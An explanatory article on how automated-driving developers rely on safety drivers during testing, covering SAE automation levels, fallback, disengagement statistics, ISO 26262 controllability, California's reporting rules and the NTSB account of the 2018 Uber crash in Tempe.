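# Relying on the safety driver for unexpected driving situations, and what driverless operation needs instead

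## What a safety driver does, and what changes at level 4

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. Companies building an ADS for taxis or lorries commonly test it on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driving seat who supervises the ADS and takes over when it errs or meets something it cannot handle. They eventually want to operate level 4 vehicles with no safety driver. A level 4 system drives and handles its own failures within stated conditions, without needing a human to take over. Something else must then do all the work the safety driver did, and it is easy to underestimate how much work that is.

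Take an ordinary case. A test car reaches a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. A worker is waving traffic past, over a solid line and into a lane that normally carries oncoming cars. A competent safety driver gets through this in a few seconds and may not remember it at the end of the shift. Taken apart, it looks like this:

| Step | What the safety driver does | Who could do it with the seat empty |
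|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that the lane ahead is closed and that a person is directing traffic | The ADS |
| Interpret | Reads the wave as permission to cross the solid line | The ADS, or a remote person if the ADS asks for help |
| Decide | Chooses a path and a moment, or waits | The ADS, perhaps along a path that a remote person suggests |
| Steer | Takes the wheel and drives round the cones | The ADS |
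| Resume | Returns to the lane and switches the ADS back on | The ADS, a remote person, or a crew that travels to the car |

Only the ADS can fill the role in the first row, because a remote helper who waits for requests learns of the cones only if the ADS has already registered that something is wrong. People forget the last row because a car that has stopped safely in front of the cones has avoided a crash, but it is still blocking the road.

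### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the driving task into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of the task. By this definition, the first four rows of the table are all driving, and handling the cones is not a separate service for a human to provide.

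The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that an ADS is designed for. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the ODD of Waymo's driverless taxi service around Phoenix, Arizona. It includes roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at any time of day or night, but excludes heavy rain and dust storms.

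Fallback is the response when the ADS can no longer drive as intended. At level 4 the ADS must perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. The driving needed to reach it, such as pulling onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. Depending on what has failed and where, SAE International allows the vehicle to leave the traffic lanes, return to its depot or just stop in its current path, so a car stopped in a live lane can qualify. UN drafters also seem to find "minimal" too generous a term. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the draft UN rules with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

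A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends during a test, either because the safety driver takes over or because the system hands back control. Counts of disengagements depend heavily on the definition used. Schwall and colleagues include every event in which the automated mode ends, and note that some California regulations use the term only for certain safety-relevant events. They also report that only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety.

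### Who watches the road, and who takes over

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in whether a human has to watch the road while the system is working normally, and whether a human has to take over as the fallback when it is not. Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, put both questions into a flow chart for a consortium of six carmakers. A system that both steers and controls speed is level 2 if a human has to watch the road. It is level 3 if nobody has to watch but somebody has to take over, and level 4 if neither is needed and the system works only in limited conditions.

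The consortium compared the three levels using the example of a car that is driving itself in a traffic jam and comes to a disabled vehicle or fallen debris. At level 2, the automation does not have to recognise the obstruction, because the driver is supposed to be looking. At level 3, the system must recognise it early enough for a driver who was not looking to take over. At level 4, the system must recognise it, find what Tellis calls a "safe harbor" and drive there. It must also judge when handing control to a human would be dangerous, and keep control in those cases.

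A system that can stop itself only some of the time does not qualify as level 4. SAE International gives the example of a system that can do so only when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, which it classifies as level 3. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has a new plain descriptor for level 4, which is automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The descriptor does not require the vehicle to finish the trip, so a level 4 vehicle can meet it and still need help at the cones.

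The levels also describe what a system's designers intend, not how well it performs. Under SAE International's definitions, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, a prototype can be labeled "level 4" on its first day of testing, even if a safety driver intervenes every few minutes and nobody has shown that the system can do without those interventions.

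### People who resemble safety drivers

The customer in a level 2 car has a very similar job to a safety driver. Both have to watch the road continuously and correct the system without being prompted. But the customer's supervision is a permanent part of the product, while the company means to remove the safety driver. Their training also differs. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's operators as leaving navigation, path planning and control to the ADS and specialising in monitoring it, ready to take over at any time.

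A level 3 customer has, in principle, an easier job than a safety driver. The customer may look away, but must respond when the system issues a request or when the vehicle has obviously failed, as with a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear without watching it. The system then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the customer takes over. A safety driver cannot rely on an alarm, because the failures that matter in testing include ones the ADS has not detected.

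Some operators put an employee in the passenger seat as a stage between using a safety driver and driverless operation. This monitor can understand traffic cones and hand signals as well as a safety driver, but has no steering wheel or pedals. If the company has fitted a stop control, the monitor can halt the car when there is danger but cannot drive it through a detour.

In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle gives advice or permission while the ADS keeps performing the driving task. A remote assistant might draw a path round the cones, which the car then drives by itself. Someone who steers and brakes the car from a distance is a remote driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. Remote assistance is becoming an occupation with its own standards. In August the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published guidance on remote assistants'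 qualifications, assessment and recurrent training, and on the design of their interfaces (AVSC, 2026).

### Nominal behaviour and three kinds of anomaly

Nominal behaviour is how the vehicle drives when its components work and it is in a situation that its designers specified or its training data cover. An anomaly is a situation or internal fault that the design does not cover, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, an empty bag in the road is harmless but can still stop a car.

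Engineers have the longest experience with *internal faults*. SAE International gives the example of a sticking brake caliper that pulls the car to the left. In a level 2 car, the driver notices the drift and corrects it, or switches the feature off. In a level 4 car, the ADS itself has to recognise the drift, correct it, and continue in a reduced mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

In an *unfamiliar external situation*, every component works, but the scene outside fits nothing the designers planned for. In another of SAE International's examples, a level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. In this example the ADS at least treats the object as a problem.

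A *familiar object whose meaning has changed* may give even less warning. Suppose a police officer stands in a junction and holds up a hand to stop traffic that has a green light. The light is working, the camera has a clear view of it, and the software correctly classifies it as green, but acting on it would be a mistake. SAE International considers a related case, in which an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, and concludes that the officer is not driving the car remotely. The officer has only created a condition for the ADS to sense, so understanding the instruction remains part of the driving task.

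The worker at the cones is an example of both of the last two kinds. The layout of the closure may be new to the system, and the worker's wave overrides a solid line that the car would normally have to obey. Driverless fleets have had trouble in construction zones.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) divides driving situations differently, into nominal, critical and failure situations. "Failure" corresponds roughly to an internal fault. "Critical" suggests urgency, and European Union definitions in EUR-Lex also connect critical driving situations with immediate action to avoid a crash. When a worker calmly waves cars past some cones, nothing is urgent and nothing has failed, so a regulator could reasonably classify the scene as "nominal". The automated driving system (ADS) would then have to be able to drive through it.

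### Leaving the ODD and meeting an anomaly inside it

A vehicle can encounter unexpected situations even while it stays within its ODD. The officer at the green light may be standing in fine weather, in the middle of the mapped area, on a road the car has driven many times. A vehicle can also leave its ODD predictably, as one approved only for daylight does at dusk.

The distinction matters because, under SAE International's definition, two things trigger fallback: a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, and an exit from the ODD. The cones need not involve either. SAE International's own example of remote assistance is a level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks *within* its ODD, reports that it cannot get past, and receives a new path from a remote person. As long as nothing has broken, SAE International counts this as "routine/normal" operation, a much broader category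 than nominal behaviour as defined above.

A developer could exclude roadworks from the ODD, as some do. One of the sample ODDs in the same taxonomy requires a motorway with good lane markings and no construction, and Tellis treats debris and disabled vehicles as outside the domain. Excluding roadworks makes them an ODD exit and gives the ADS a clear duty to perform the fallback, but it does not help the car detect that it has left the ODD when a crew put the cones down twenty minutes ago and no map shows them. Even visible changes require judgement. A brief stretch of faded lane markings need not count as an exit, and SAE International leaves it to the ADS to determine when conditions have changed enough to require fallback. A safety driver on board also makes that judgement, usually without thinking of it in those terms.

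### What a good test record establishes

Good performance with a safety driver is evidence only that the ADS and the driver are safe together, in the conditions they drove in. A low collision count could come from an ADS that seldom errs or from one that errs fairly often beside an alert driver. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not show whether the ADS would be safe or unsafe without the driver. How often the two fail as a pair is a separate question.

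Waymo has said much the same about its own testing. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that an event with an operator on board may end differently than it would have in driverless mode, and they tried to estimate the difference. For each disengagement, they simulated what the software would have done if the operator had not taken over, using the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover. Where the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, they used a model of human collision avoidance to estimate how that road user would probably have reacted. Over 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020, they counted 18 actual contacts, many of them trivial. The simulations added 29 that operators had apparently prevented, so the on-road record alone contained 18 of the 47 events.

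These figures are old and describe 2019 software. The ADS also performed better than the ratio suggests. Nearly all of the 47 events involved an error by another road user, none looked likely to cause severe injury, and more than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. Some takeovers only saved time. In the paper's hypothetical example, an operator overrides a car that is slowing for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross. The paper describes such simulations as informative but not definitive, since the result depends on how the modelled humans react.

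Driverless operation, though, requires proof about the ADS itself. UN News (2026) reports that the new global rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk. A developer does this through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. If the stated use has nobody in the driving seat, miles with a safety driver still count as evidence, but how much they count depends on what the driver contributed. Simulated contacts measure only part of that contribution, because the replays cover only a few seconds after the takeover and detect only collisions. A car that stopped in front of the cones and stayed there would hit nobody, so it would be counted in the 99.9%, even though the safety driver who steered it round them would have done all five jobs in the table.

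## How development comes to depend on the safety driver

When a safety driver steers around cones, the car keeps a recording, and engineers use such recordings to decide what to fix next. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving systems. The interviewees followed no universal sequence of tests, but they described a cycle in which problems on the road are used in the next round of testing. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the cycle works than of how common each version is.

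### The test-and-fix loop

A company installs a build, a particular version of the software, in its test cars and sends them onto public roads. When a car reaches the cones, the safety driver takes over. By then the car has stored its sensor data, location and speed, and the time when automated driving ended.

Somebody then has to label the event by cause and by whether the driver or the system ended automated driving. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of California reports in which planning accounted for 35% of disengagements, hardware and software for 26%, perception for 21% and control for 7%. The shares are old, but the categories still show why it is difficult to assign a cause. The worker's wave has no obvious category, and the cones belong under perception if the ADS missed the closure but under planning if it detected the closure and found no way through.

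Next, engineers try to reproduce the event in simulation. According to Schwall and colleagues, engineers at Waymo use a replay that reveals room for improvement to test a software change, and they add the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. But one practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are difficult to reproduce under identical conditions, even when test teams and suppliers work on them together. Nobody interviewed offered a general solution for such failures. Another practitioner had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions.

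After engineers change the software, they run regression tests to check that the new version still passes the scenarios the old one passed. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes how Uber ran every release through a set of representative road scenarios in simulation. A build that passes goes into the cars, and the loop starts again.

None of the interviewees had a settled rule for how much testing is enough. To decide when to stop, they used coverage measures, mileage targets, requirements they had fixed in advance and their own experience, and some admitted that time and money also played a part.

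### What the driver goes on supplying

The loop works well for errors that recur, that the log captures and that engineers can replay. But once the safety driver takes over, the log records a person driving, and the ADS never has to resolve the situation itself.

Detecting problems is the first task that stays with the safety driver. If the driver takes over when the ADS has registered no problem, engineers can correct the driving error behind the takeover and still leave the car unable to detect the next similar error. They may also never learn of some faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that developers may not report a sensor failure if another component compensated for it, or if nobody noticed it and no crash followed.

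The log records even less about how the driver interpreted the situation. It shows the path the driver took round the cones, but not why the driver thought that path was allowed. An engineer who watches the video can work out the reason and add a rule for waving workers, but that rule may not cover the next worker, who may hold up a sign or point at a gap.

Choosing where to stop can look like a solved problem while a safety driver is there to take the wheel. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function could misread a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The automated driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.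 Shutting down is a tolerable response to a location error if an alert person has their hands near the wheel, but otherwise it leaves nobody driving the car. When the state reinstated the company's permit, it required a safety driver.

Song and colleagues heard that software, hardware and integration faults interrupt tests and force repeated restarts. These restarts are only a nuisance as long as someone is already in the car to do them.

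While a safety driver is in the seat, nobody has to write requirements for handling unexpected situations. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and related posts on vehicle safety, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) doubt that driving more miles and fixing each problem as it turns up would eventually cover all of these situations. They call this approach "fly-fix-fly", an aerospace term, and think it works best on a system that is nearly perfect to begin with.

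Their main reason is that unusual situations have a heavy tail, meaning that there are a great many kinds and each is very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation that would defeat an ADS, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur about once every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about a hundred of them, nearly all different. If engineers fixed every one perfectly, the ADS would be defeated only about 1% less often.

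The fixes can also introduce new faults, so in their view a developer should not count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety as evidence of safety. A build that passes the whole scenario library may still have faults that the library cannot reveal.

The arithmetic is more favorable if many situations share a cause, because one software change may then deal with hundreds of them. Koopman and his co-authors do not rule that out, but they want engineering analysis to support it. They also point out that unusual events can occur together, as in a blizzard or when people wear costumes on Halloween. During testing, each car has a safety driver to handle them, but in a driverless fleet one defect could affect cars across the city on the same evening, before anyone can issue a fix.

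### Controllability, and what the base vehicle assumes

Another dependence predates the ADS because it comes from the ordinary vehicle that developers often add the ADS to, such as the Chrysler Pacifica in Waymo's 2019 fleet. Carmakers assess faults in such vehicles under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

Under the standard, engineers rate each hazardous event in three ways. Severity is how badly it could hurt people, exposure is how common the driving situation is, and controllability is how well the people involved could avert the harm. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require stricter methods for developing and testing the part and tighter limits on how often its hardware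 may fail.

Controllability strongly affects an event's ASIL. In *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) rate one event at the highest severity (S3), the highest exposure (E4) and the worst controllability (C3), which gives ASIL D. Improving controllability to C1 lowers the event two levels to ASIL B.

In a conventional car, the driver usually provides the control. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), argue that an ADS added to such a car becomes responsible for everything the original engineers assumed the driver would do. Their examples include holding the car straight after a tyre bursts, and steering to a stop by starlight after the headlights fail. If the ADS cannot do these things, the safety argument for the base vehicle no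 longer holds, even though none of the vehicle's parts have changed. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, makes the general point that safety engineering could once rely on a human as the final safeguard, but future systems cannot.

Partial brake loss, another of their examples, shows what inheriting a duty involves. Suppose the carmaker rated a loss of brake power assistance S3 and E4, and also C1 because almost any driver will respond by pressing harder. (The ratings are invented for illustration.) By the combination above, the brake assistance needed only ASIL B. If the driver is removed and nothing replaces what the driver did, C1 could become C3, which calls for ASIL D.

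Now suppose the fault halves the car's deceleration, from 6 to 3 metres per second squared. From 40 miles per hour, the stopping distance doubles from about 27 metres to about 53. A human driver feels the pedal go hard and pushes. An ADS has to do all of the following:

1. Notice that the car is slowing less than it commanded, and tell this apart from a wet road or a heavy load.
2. Get more force from the brakes, if the actuator that replaced the driver's foot can supply it.
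3. Recalculate every following distance and approach speed for a car that now needs twice the room.
4. Pick a place to stop that it can reach with the braking it has left.
5. Stay there until someone has repaired the car.

A safety driver hides everything on this list. The driver, whose foot is still over the pedal, stops the car, and the team logs one disengagement under "hardware". A mechanic then repairs the brakes. The software may well stay unchanged, because the fault counts as fixed in the development loop.

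Koopman and his co-authors are most worried about companies that build an ADS as a kit for someone else's vehicle, because they may never see the carmaker's analysis and have to guess its assumptions. They recommend obtaining or reconstructing those assumptions, working through how each component could fail, and expecting defects already reported in comparable production cars to occur. Those defects include delayed braking, unwanted acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the true direction of travel. A carmaker that builds its own ADS has an easier task, at least in theory. Developers can also fit a separate safety channel that stops the car when the main system fails, but that channel needs its own way to cope with the weak brakes.

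### What university prototypes do instead

Nolte and colleagues at TU Braunschweig worked on an unmanned truck, which had no driver to rate, so they based controllability on the other road users. The truck follows a road crew along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at up to 10 kilometres per hour and shields the workers from traffic. If it swerved into moving traffic at full steering lock, drivers would have little chance of avoiding it, which led to a controllability rating of C3 and an ASIL D. The team therefore limited the truck's leftward steering to 3 degrees. It would then drift across more slowly, other drivers could cope better, and the controllability rating became C1.

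That only reduces the hazard, so they added a second goal, that the truck must always keep a safe distance from the lane marking. They then used a graph of the skills needed to follow the shoulder to trace what this goal depends on. In their example, keeping at least 0.28 metres from the line means the steering controller may overshoot by no more than 0.28 metres. During operation, the same graph is meant to hold live measurements of how well each skill is working. They call a vehicle "self-aware" if it compares its current performance with its limits, as a driver does when the steering feels less precise than usual.

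The truck can stop safely almost anywhere it goes, which is a great advantage. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that a safe state is hard to define for vehicles that do more.

UNICARagil, a German project that built four driverless prototypes for city traffic, had to analyse a much wider range of driving. The usual method under ISO 26262 combines every possible malfunction with every driving scene, and experts must assess each combination. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* that earlier work using this method produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for one limited driverless use.

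Many of these are duplicates. Graubohm and colleagues list nine types of malfunction, from poor lane detection to a defective wheel, that could all make a car veer into the oncoming lane. The researchers instead start from *D*, the set of ways the car's visible motion could differ from what it should be, mainly through missing or improper acceleration, braking and change of direction. Experts then assess |*D*| × |*S*| combinations, and veering into the oncoming lane appears once.

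This also captures some of what a safety driver does, since a driver reacts to a veering car without first working out which component caused the problem. It can even cover wrong behaviour that no single malfunction causes. But the analysts have to describe the right behaviour for each scene beforehand, so the analysis misses any scene they didn't think of.

The project then had to decide when its prototypes could run. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe five release stages:

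| Stage | What the release permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual driving on test sites at up to about 5 km/h |
| 2 | Manual driving on test sites |
| 3 | Tests of automated functions, with safety drivers as the fallback |
| 4 | Rehearsals of the demonstration without guests |
| 5 | Public demonstration on a test track |

A committee read the evidence before deciding on each release. For the last stage, the evidence came to about 700 pages per prototype. An independent certification agency also made a recommendation. In May 2023 the vehicles drove in public without drivers, and three of them carried passengers.

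They still relied on people, though. Marshals beside the track could stop a vehicle at once by radio, and organisers kept outsiders away from the driving corridors. The prototypes had an automatic "safe halt" function, but it was experimental, so the safety engineers could not rely on it and had to treat it as another possible source of malfunctions. That seems right for a demonstration, but it leaves the marshals doing part of the safety driver's job. Loba and colleagues also list as unresolved how a later modification affects an earlier approval, and how to know in advance which regression tests it will require. A company that often releases new builds faces both questions repeatedly.

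### California's disengagement counts

California has published the best-known record of takeovers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports over 9 million test miles on the state's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025. The California State Assembly paper adds that 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, so a person was in the driving seat for a little over half.

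The California DMV states that its disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, and there are good reasons to believe it. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* still uses them to compare miles per disengagement in 2025, giving under 700 for Nuro, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. Gaps that large may well reflect real differences between the companies.

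The state's definition covers takeovers that safe operation requires, but each company decides for itself which ones count, as The Robot Report noted when writing about the 2023 figures. Two companies with identical software could report very different numbers if one told its drivers to take over whenever they saw cones and the other told them to wait until the car was in difficulty. The first would look far worse, though it may well be the safer one to share a road with. The figures also vary because companies test on different streets, in different traffic and at different times of day.

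The reports leave out driving on private roads and in other states, simulation, systems below level 3, and vehicles operating under a deployment permit. Goytia (2026), in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, reports that Tesla again logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often people had to correct its level 2 cars.

Even for one company, a falling count of driver takeovers is weak evidence of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and that sometimes neither the driver nor the ADS notices a danger and the car avoids harm by luck. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and step in less, including when they should step in. The latest update may also have made the car worse, and the earlier trend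 would not show it. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests, but warn that treating it as a safety score rewards companies for lowering the count.

The state has now dropped the measure. Under rules of 28 April 2026, companies instead report system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in an active lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes it lasted and whether the car blocked emergency vehicles. This is an improvement for driverless cars, because it records when a car fails to get moving again. Reports on cars with safety drivers, however, may now leave out some takeovers. A takeover counts when it responds to a system failure, and no system failed at the cones, so a company could reasonably omit that one.

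### Why developers test this way

Safety drivers are still worth using, because an immature ADS has to drive in real traffic at some point, and it is much better for the public if a trained person can correct it. Waymo's operators, for example, apparently prevented 29 contacts. Developers can also keep the most hazardous work off public roads. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed used simulation for rare and dangerous situations, proving grounds for real vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads for interactions that neither represents well.

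Road testing also finds situations that nobody listed. A simulator can run a scenario a million times with small variations, but someone has to think of the scenario. Although Koopman, Kane and Black have doubts about fly-fix-fly, they say that even a perfect simulator does not settle which rare events matter. Their examples of unexpected conditions for an ADS include a unique road sign and a light haze that a person would hardly notice.

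They suggest that ordinary cars with human drivers could collect much of this data without exposing the public to experimental software. This is a fair objection to testing an ADS early and widely, but the "human filter" they warn about limits it. People avoid some situations without thinking, for example by slowing before a tight bend, so data from human driving contains few examples of what happens to a car that does not slow. A test car that drives itself gets into different kinds of trouble, and the safety driver is there to prevent a crash.

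California now requires this practice by law. Under the April rules, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver for most light vehicles, and 500,000 for heavy lorries, before it can get a driverless permit. How well this protects the public depends on how reliably drivers catch the failures that occur in those miles. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that catching failures becomes harder as the ADS matures, because people supervise less well when they seldom have anything to correct.

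## How reliably safety drivers catch failures

A supervised test car puts someone in danger when the ADS makes a dangerous error and the safety driver corrects it too late, wrongly or not at all. Koopman and Osyk model the rate of these failures as the ADS's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the driver fails to mitigate the failure. The combined failure rate of the ADS and driver also includes other failures, because a driver can cause a crash by taking over when nothing is wrong.

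### How a better ADS can make a worse pair

The development loop lowers the first number in the product, but it can raise the second as drivers get less to correct. The second number depends on what Koopman and Osyk call supervisability: how well a human can catch a system's failures, given how often they occur and what form they take. They describe five regions that an ADS may pass through as it matures:

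1. *Frequent dangerous failures.* If the car tries to leave the road every few seconds, the supervisor should end the test. Such a car does not belong on a public road.
2. *Moderately frequent failures.* The supervisor stays alert because the next failure is probably only seconds or minutes away. The main risks are a badly executed takeover and, eventually, fatigue.
3. *Infrequent failures.* The supervisor loses focus or loses track of the traffic, and then responds late or wrongly.
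4. *Very infrequent failures, most of which the ADS detects.* A warning can bring back even a fairly disengaged driver, provided it comes early enough.
5. *Almost no failures.* The supervisor is there in case the developer is wrong about that.

Infrequent failures are the most dangerous of these for road testing, because the ADS still errs often enough to hurt people, while the supervisor has become much less likely to step in. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". When failures are rarer still, supervisors are no better at catching them, but this matters less because the ADS on its own is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver.

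Some invented figures show how the valley arises:

| Miles per dangerous ADS failure | Share the safety driver misses | Miles per unmitigated failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2,000,000 |

The ADS in the second row fails dangerously a tenth as often as the one in the first row, but unmitigated failures are twice as common. Over the 50,000 test miles that California requires for most light vehicles, the earlier ADS would average 50 dangerous failures, of which the driver would miss 0.5. The later ADS would average five, of which the driver would miss one. A tenfold reduction in dangerous failures does not reduce unmitigated failures if the driver also starts to miss ten times as large a share.

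Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical. They drew one for a system that is easier to supervise and one for a system that is harder to supervise, and the harder one has a stretch where the test car is less safe than a conventional car with a human driver. The curves cannot show how deep the valley is for any real company. They do support making supervision stricter as the ADS moves from immature to moderately mature, although a company will be tempted to relax it as takeovers become rarer.

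### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

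| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
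| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed, so each change left it with no record of Herzberg's movement. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

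At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The driver got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. With 0.2 seconds left, the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

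The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was modelling its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

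Uber's design therefore depended on the safety driver in the situations where the ADS would not brake. Its procedures required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact, at about the moment the radar first detected Herzberg. The driver looked up with about one second left, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

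The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance from trusting a machine. Little in her record pointed to a problem. She had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes, had driven this route in automated mode 73 times, and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Earlier on the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after the ADS warned her that it was disengaging, but the alarm before the crash came far too late for her to prevent it.

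Investigators also faulted Uber for rarely reviewing recordings from its driver-facing cameras, and for not adequately recognising the risk of complacency or developing effective ways to counter it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan, and that it had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. A new tablet had simplified the monitoring task, but the NTSB found that removing the second person still increased the demands on the first and removed a safeguard. The agency counted Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of drivers among the contributing causes, along with Herzberg's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

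Uber's earlier crash record would have given little warning. Over about the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

The crash also suggests that a driver's attention can lapse well before failures become rare. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (Templeton, 2018) repeats a reported figure of one intervention every 13 miles at Uber. The Tempe route was an 11.2-mile loop, so at that rate a driver would have intervened slightly less than once a lap. Most interventions presumably prevented nothing serious, and one driver's behaviour doesn't show where the valley lies for everyone. Still, about half an hour between interventions is much longer than the "seconds or minutes" that Koopman and Osyk expect to keep a supervisor alert.

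### What experiments have measured

The failure in Tempe was silent, meaning the system gave no useful warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged silent failures in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, supervised a car that kept overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane rural road at 50 kilometres per hour. Each person completed eight automated runs of about 103 seconds. At some point in every run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected the motorcycle, and would have hit it if the participant had not intervened.

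In half the runs, participants had "traded control", under which the automation steers until the person turns the wheel with more than a light force. In the other half, they had "haptic shared control", under which the person and the automation both apply force to the wheel the whole time. Participants reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control and came closer in time to a collision. The difference in reaction time may partly come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to identify the start of the response. Participants also gave slightly higher ratings for "sufficient control" after runs in which they had reacted more slowly, which is a reason not to rely on safety drivers' own confidence.

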